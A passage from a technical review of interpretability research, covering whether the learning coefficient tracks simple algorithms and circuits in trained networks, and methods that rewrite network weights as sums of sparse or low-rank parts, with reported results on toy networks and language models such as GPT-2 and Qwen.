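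However, a network that follows the rule can have the same coefficient as a lookup table if its weights can change in ways that break the rule. Lžičař trained small ordinary networks to add modulo 5, 7 and 11 with perfect accuracy. They allowed 100, 294 and 1,210 independent changes, the same as a lookup table. Lžičař also tested untrained networks for modulo 5 and 7, and they allowed as many changes as the trained ones. When Lžičař counted only changes that respect the rule, the trained networks allowed 4, 6 and 10, but counting this way requires already knowing the rule.

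These counts include changes that barely affect the predictions, but sampling at a coarser scale gives those changes little weight. Lakkapragada cites a 2023 project in which the estimated coefficient of networks that had learned modular addition grew in proportion to p, as the shared rule's coefficient does. The lookup table's coefficient grows with p³. Estimates may therefore be more informative about an algorithm than exact counts are, because they discount small effects.

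### Attention heads and memorised examples

The most encouraging evidence for a link between the learning coefficient and interpretability comes from comparing parts of one network. Wang and colleagues studied a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. They estimated a refined learning coefficient for each head by changing only that head's weights.

The heads' coefficients followed different paths during training, and automatically grouping similar paths recovered the types of head that the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow rules that are easy to state. Induction heads, for example, continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text and "Harry" appears again, they make "Potter" more likely. Heads with high coefficients memorised common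 phrases, including phrases with gaps, and those with higher coefficients memorised more of them.

Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficient on different kinds of text. On computer code, it rose for the induction heads and fell for the heads that memorise phrases. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one of them had a much higher coefficient on code. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters, so the coefficient had helped them learn something new about the head.

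This fits the optimists' view that low coefficients go with general rules, but it isn't a direct test of readability. The evidence comes from 16 heads in one small model, and the researchers judged which descriptions were simple. A head that has memorised a thousand phrases takes longer to describe than an induction head, but each phrase may be easy to understand.

*Interpreting Complexity* applies a similar idea to single inputs. It describes a small network trained on handwritten digits, a tenth of which had wrong labels that the network had to memorise. When the sampler changed the weights, the loss rose more on the mislabelled digits than on the others, which supports the idea that memorised answers depend on precisely set weights. In a network trained on correct labels, the digits with the largest rises in loss were mostly misshapen or ambiguous. Measuring these rises could help people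 decide which of a network's answers to doubt, although it doesn't explain how the network produces them.

### Following circuits through training

If the coefficient reflects how a network computes its answers, it should change when circuits form. Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B at 154 points during training. They first identified a circuit for matching brackets, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers, without using the loss around the weights. When they removed the directions that represent open brackets, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions hardly changed it.

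They then measured the average curvature of the loss around each component's weights. Curvature is related to the learning coefficient, but it measures how steeply the loss rises, whereas the coefficient depends on how many directions it rises in. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it.

That correlation overstates how closely curvature tracks the ablation effects of individual components. Curvature correlated almost as well, at 0.50, with changes in the median ablation effect over all components, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When the researchers paired each component with another chosen at random, the correlation was 0.26. Some of the association still seems specific to individual components, since 82% of them matched their own ablation effects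 better than such pairings would predict.

A count of the directions in which the loss rises, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component but tracked circuit formation poorly. Changes in the count correlated at 0.47 with changes in ablation effects for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those in it. According to Ji and colleagues, a component that has joined the circuit mostly gets stronger in directions that already matter. A head can double its influence on the answer without changing the count.

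At the end of training, sampled estimates of the coefficient ranked the components in much the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the coefficient identifies important components, which can still be impossible for a person to explain.

An informal test in 2026 found similar problems in the toy network that compresses features into two hidden values. In the textbook case, the weight matrix's effective rank jumps from about 1.81 to 2 as the network rearranges its features. With the same settings and 20 random starting points, only about a quarter of the runs had a clean jump. In those runs, the learning coefficient was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But the coefficient also drifted when there was no such change. With features active on 70%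 of inputs, the network keeps just two features and has no superposition, yet the drift was about three times as large as with features active on 30%. The features also appeared well before the jump. A change in the coefficient therefore does not by itself show that a circuit has formed.

Experiments on grokking have given equally mixed results. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 and estimated the coefficient before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. The experiment tested the hypothesis that the combined change in loss and coefficient predicts how long grokking takes. The trend had the expected direction but fitted the data poorly. In a similar experiment with toy networks of superposition, even the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

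### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet used the coefficient to influence what a network learns. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of each. Its answers on the omitted sequences showed which rule it had learned.

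The researchers estimated how each training example affects the coefficient of each solution. By the Bayesian formula, raising a solution's coefficient should make training less likely to find it. They created examples that are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding these to the training data raised the coefficient of the nesting networks but barely changed that of the counting networks. They then trained 100 new networks on this data, and all of them learned to count. Their average accuracy on the omitted sequences was 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data.

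The researchers designed a second set of examples to raise the coefficient of the counting networks. Instead, the examples lowered the coefficients of both the counting and the nesting networks, and the nesting networks' fell more. The difference between the two still moved in the intended direction, and more networks learned to check the nesting. Average accuracy on the omitted sequences rose to 49.7%. The result matches the theory, but the researchers' method for predicting how new examples would affect the coefficients had failed. The new data could also have changed what the networks learned in ways unrelated to the coefficient.

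Wang and Murfet identified the rules from the networks' answers and didn't compare how hard each rule was to find in the weights. Both rules are easy for a person to state, so favouring one over the other doesn't show that a lower coefficient makes a network easier to interpret.

### Comparing low- and high-coefficient networks

No published study seems to compare the readability of networks with low and high coefficients. The comparison of attention heads comes closest, but all its heads belong to one network. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the coefficient can distinguish between models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar, so such a study should be possible.

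Researchers could train many networks on the same task, varying the size of the training steps as Lau and colleagues did, and select networks with equal accuracy but different coefficients. Other researchers who don't know the coefficients could then look for circuits of equal faithfulness, describe the neurons and try to predict the networks' errors. Matching for accuracy would be essential because the networks with lower coefficients in Lau and colleagues' experiments were also more accurate. The researchers could also repeat the test after rewriting each network to remove its redundant weights. If low-coefficient networks were easier to interpret only after the rewriting, that would support the claims that they use simpler algorithms and that degeneracy hides those algorithms.

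## Rewriting trained weights as a sum of simple parts

If a trained network's weights hide a simple computation, researchers can look for a simpler way to write the network's function without changing it. They have tried expressing the activations in new coordinates, splitting the weights into sums of small pieces, and using products of sparse matrices.

### New coordinates for each layer

The Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each layer's activations new coordinates. It drops directions along which the activations don't vary and directions that don't affect the next layer. It then rotates and rescales the rest so that each direction in one layer affects few directions in the next.

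The earlier example of degeneracy shows how this can help. Two neurons always have the same activation, and the next layer reads them with weights of 5 and −4.9. We can replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which have weights of about 0.07 and 7. The difference is always zero, so we can delete it along with its large weight, which leaves one connection with a weight of about 0.07.

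On networks trained for modular addition and on small image classifiers, the method found directions that mattered more to the computation and interacted more sparsely than those found by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. On language models, it did not substantially improve interpretability or sparsity. Superposition is a likely reason, since new coordinates can't separate more features than the layer has dimensions.

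### Short descriptions of a network and of one input

A layer's weights can be written as a sum of more parts than the layer has dimensions. This makes the description of the whole layer longer, but it can make the description of what the layer does on one input much shorter.

Suppose a 50 by 50 weight matrix implements 100 mechanisms, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Each input uses three of them, and the other 97 contribute almost nothing. Each mechanism is a rank-one matrix, so it takes 50 + 50 = 100 numbers to write down. The table uses 8 bits per number.

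| Description | Whole layer | One input |
|---|---|---|
| The matrix as it is | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| The fewest rank-one parts (50) | 40,000 bits | 40,000 bits |
| The 100 mechanisms | 80,000 bits | 2,417 bits |

The last figure is 2,400 bits for the three mechanisms plus log₂C(100, 3), or about 17 bits, to specify which three they are.

The shortest description of the whole layer is the matrix itself. The shortest description made of rank-one parts has 50 of them, the matrix's rank. But 50 parts can't represent 100 mechanisms separately, so the parts have to blend mechanisms together, and a typical input would use all 50 parts. The list of 100 mechanisms is four times as long as the matrix, but explaining one answer requires reading only three entries.

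### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues designed a method to minimise the description for each input, and introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list θ and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, that add up to θ. A component can include weights from several layers. Training repeats these steps:

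1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
2. Add up only the k components with the largest effects, and run the network with that sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to reduce three losses.

The three losses are

faithfulness = average of (θ − Σ P)² over all the weights

minimality = difference between the outputs in steps 1 and 2

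simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ, summed over the components in use

The λ are the singular values of a component's matrices, which measure how strongly it acts along separate directions, and p is between 0 and 1. This penalty favours low rank. With p = 1/2, for example, the penalty is 1 for singular values of (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (0.5, 0.5).

The researchers tested the method on the network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The method found five components, each containing the weights of one feature and almost nothing else. The components pointed in nearly the same directions as the original weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition could have found at most two components, because the matrix has rank 2.

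A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, even though the functions share neurons. Some components also contained part of a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers split the neurons between two layers.

Braun and colleagues considered the method suitable only for toy networks. It often needed extensive tuning, and the pentagon required a different way of estimating the components' effects. Each component can also take as much memory as the whole network.

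### Random and adversarial ablation

A decomposition can meet the first two aims and still explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case with a made-up component for every training example. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own example, and one leftover component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component on any input, but it is a lookup table of the network's outputs.

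A stochastic version of the method, published later in 2025, makes this kind of cheating difficult. A second network predicts the importance g of each part on each token, from 0 to 1. Training then sets the part's strength to

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0.2 can take any strength from 0.2 to 1. The output should stay the same whatever the strengths. The lookup table fails because the components for other examples would be partly on and would spoil the answer. This version also saves memory by making each part a rank-one piece of a single matrix.

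Bushnaq and colleagues found that random ablation in language models missed rare combinations of strengths that ruined the output. In 2026 they added an adversary that searches for such combinations during training, much like the circuit test described earlier.

They also added a penalty on parts that are important too often, because some parts seemed to combine two unrelated computations. Suppose two mechanisms are never used together and their sum happens to have rank one. Merging them shortens the description of the whole network, and each input still uses one part, so the existing penalties have no reason to keep them apart. For a part with total importance s over a batch of text, the new penalty is proportional to

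s · log₂(1 + s)

A merged part that is important on 64 tokens has a penalty of 385, while two separate parts that are each important on 32 tokens have a combined penalty of 323. The researchers justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used part has to be stored more precisely, since its rounding errors affect more of the text.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

The adversarial version was the first to decompose a whole language model, the 67-million-weight model that the "princess" circuit came from. The method rewrote the roughly 28 million weights outside the token embeddings as about 10,000 active parts. The model needs an average of 205 of these parts to process a token. Those 205 contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. All 10,000 contain between 15 and 38 million, which is about as many as the original weights, but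 describing what happens at one token takes far fewer.

The shorter description loses some accuracy. The original model's loss is 2.71, which rises to 2.72 with all the parts fully on and to 2.94 with only the important parts on. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

To test whether the parts are interpretable, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which the network uses a part and one on which it doesn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the parts did about as well as features from transcoders trained one layer at a time.

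The method did better on feature splitting. A transcoder given more features tends to split broad ones into narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the size researchers choose. With this method, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available increased eightfold.

The parts can also describe computations that several attention heads share. In the model's second layer, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Examining one head at a time would have shown only a fraction of this mechanism.

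In an editing test, the researchers changed one part's output so that the model would finish emoticons with the letter "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but low-rank adapters trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task for which the decomposition had unusually specific parts.

### Tests on larger models

Two later studies suggest that the adversarial method does not scale well in its current form. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method on one matrix from each of three models. The paper's method trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, and each autoencoder feature switches one rank-one part on or off. The active parts must reproduce the matrix's output, whereas the adversarial method evaluates parts by their effect on the model's final predictions.

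The table gives scores on an odd-one-out test, where guessing would give 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

In the two larger models, the interpretability of the adversarial method's parts was at or barely above chance. Adding an objective for the matrix's own output helped only slightly. In Qwen, removing the parts that Cao and colleagues had linked to a feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

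A rival ran these tests, and the method is hard to tune. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of them extensively. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble with the method. On one GPT-2 matrix, the method never came close enough to the original model's loss for a fair comparison of circuits, even after 1.6 billion tokens.

Cao and colleagues' method scores better partly because it drops two of the original requirements. The parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and arbitrary ablations of the inactive parts are allowed to change the output. The parts could therefore be readable without being the pieces that make up the model's own computation. In this respect the method resembles a transcoder, and on Qwen an ordinary transcoder scored about as well.

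The full description is also very long. Rewriting all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 with this method took 442,368 parts, which contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the matrices themselves.

### A product of two sparse matrices

Sparse weight decomposition is much cheaper. As described earlier, Yan and colleagues approximate a trained matrix W as a product AB, in which each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They minimise

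average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from sample text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B together. The algorithm adjusts one matrix while holding the other fixed, keeps the entries it can afford, and then swaps their roles.

The main comparison replaces the output matrix of one MLP layer in GPT-2. The sparsity figures below compare the number of nonzero entries in the replacement with the number in the original matrix.

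| Replacement | Tokens used | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, 50% sparse | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| Sparse factors, 75% sparse | 16,384 | 0.0083 |
| Transcoder, 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Transcoder, 12,288 features | 2.05 million | 0.0010 |
| Adversarial method, adapted to match the matrix's output | 4.19 million | 0.0009 |

All of these except the 75% sparse version have similar enough losses to compare fairly. Among them, the 50% sparse factors needed the fewest edges to reach the same sufficiency or necessity on all four tasks. The pattern was similar for a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B. The factors for that matrix needed 2,048 tokens, while the transcoders needed 67 to 134 million.

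The clearest edge counts come from the 75% sparse version, which is not matched for loss. On a task that requires choosing a larger number, its circuit had 12,303 edges, while the smaller transcoder's had 184,320, about 15 times as many. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder's circuit had 48 features. A unit in the sparse factors has 768 edges on average, which suggests a circuit of about 16 units. On this estimate, a factor of five comes from the design, which gives each unit fewer edges, and a factor of three comes from the circuit having fewer units.

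To test whether sparsity made the circuits smaller, Yan and colleagues also factorised the matrix exactly, using singular value decomposition and random rotations. These dense factors needed more edges than the sparse ones, although on some tasks they needed about as few units. When the researchers replaced a whole MLP layer instead of one matrix, the results were mixed, and transcoders did as well as their method in several comparisons.

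They also inspected six of the highest-ranked units in a circuit for the number task. In unrelated text, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements, one to commas and one to names of species. The sample is small, and a language model wrote the labels.

Sparse weight decomposition shortens the description of the whole matrix, not the description for each input. It uses no more units than the matrix's smaller dimension, 768 here, so it can't give every mechanism its own unit if there are more mechanisms than that. Its circuits can still be small because a single task may depend on only a few units, but those units may do other things on other text.

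An approximation can match the weights more closely but preserve the model's behaviour less well. At 75% sparsity, a version that uses no text had an error of 0.366 in reproducing the weights, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations, but it raised the model's loss more. The loss rises less with activation fitting because the errors are concentrated in directions the model rarely uses.

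### Are the parts unique?

A matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts in many ways. The plain two-unit network at the start used the identity matrix, which is the sum of a part that copies the first input and a part that copies the second. It is also the sum of two parts that read and write along the diagonal directions. Both sums are exact, and all four parts have rank one.

Parameter decomposition uses the data to choose between the two sums. If most inputs contain only redness or only roundness, the first sum is better because it needs one part per input instead of two. If redness and roundness usually rise and fall together, the second sum is better. The mechanisms the method finds therefore depend on the data as well as on the weights.

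Yan and colleagues say that their units can also change with the starting point, the objective and the number of nonzero entries, and that their circuits are not a unique account of the model. The adversarial method finds a stable number of parts, which is some evidence against arbitrary splitting, but two decompositions can have the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently.

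It is also unclear where one mechanism ends and another begins. The adversarial method produces rank-one pieces of single matrices, and a separate step groups pieces that tend to be important together. The number of groups depends on a setting that Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups, because most pieces made sense on their own. Braun and colleagues' original method avoids this step by letting a component span several layers, but its penalty on rank may count a computation as more complex if it is spread over two layers. They speculate that a version of the refined learning coefficient could measure simplicity without depending on how the network is divided into layers.

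The selection of parts also needs explaining. In the adversarial method, a network predicts how important each part is. Judging by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A person can read the 205 parts chosen for a token without understanding this network, but can't predict from the parts alone which ones a new input will need.

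Even a correct list of parts leaves much of the computation unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their method minimises the description of the weights in use, which is only a proxy for describing what the network does with them. Several parts can feed the same neuron, and the neuron's response depends on their total, so their effects don't simply add up. The researchers' diagrams show how strongly one part influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's answer from them alone.
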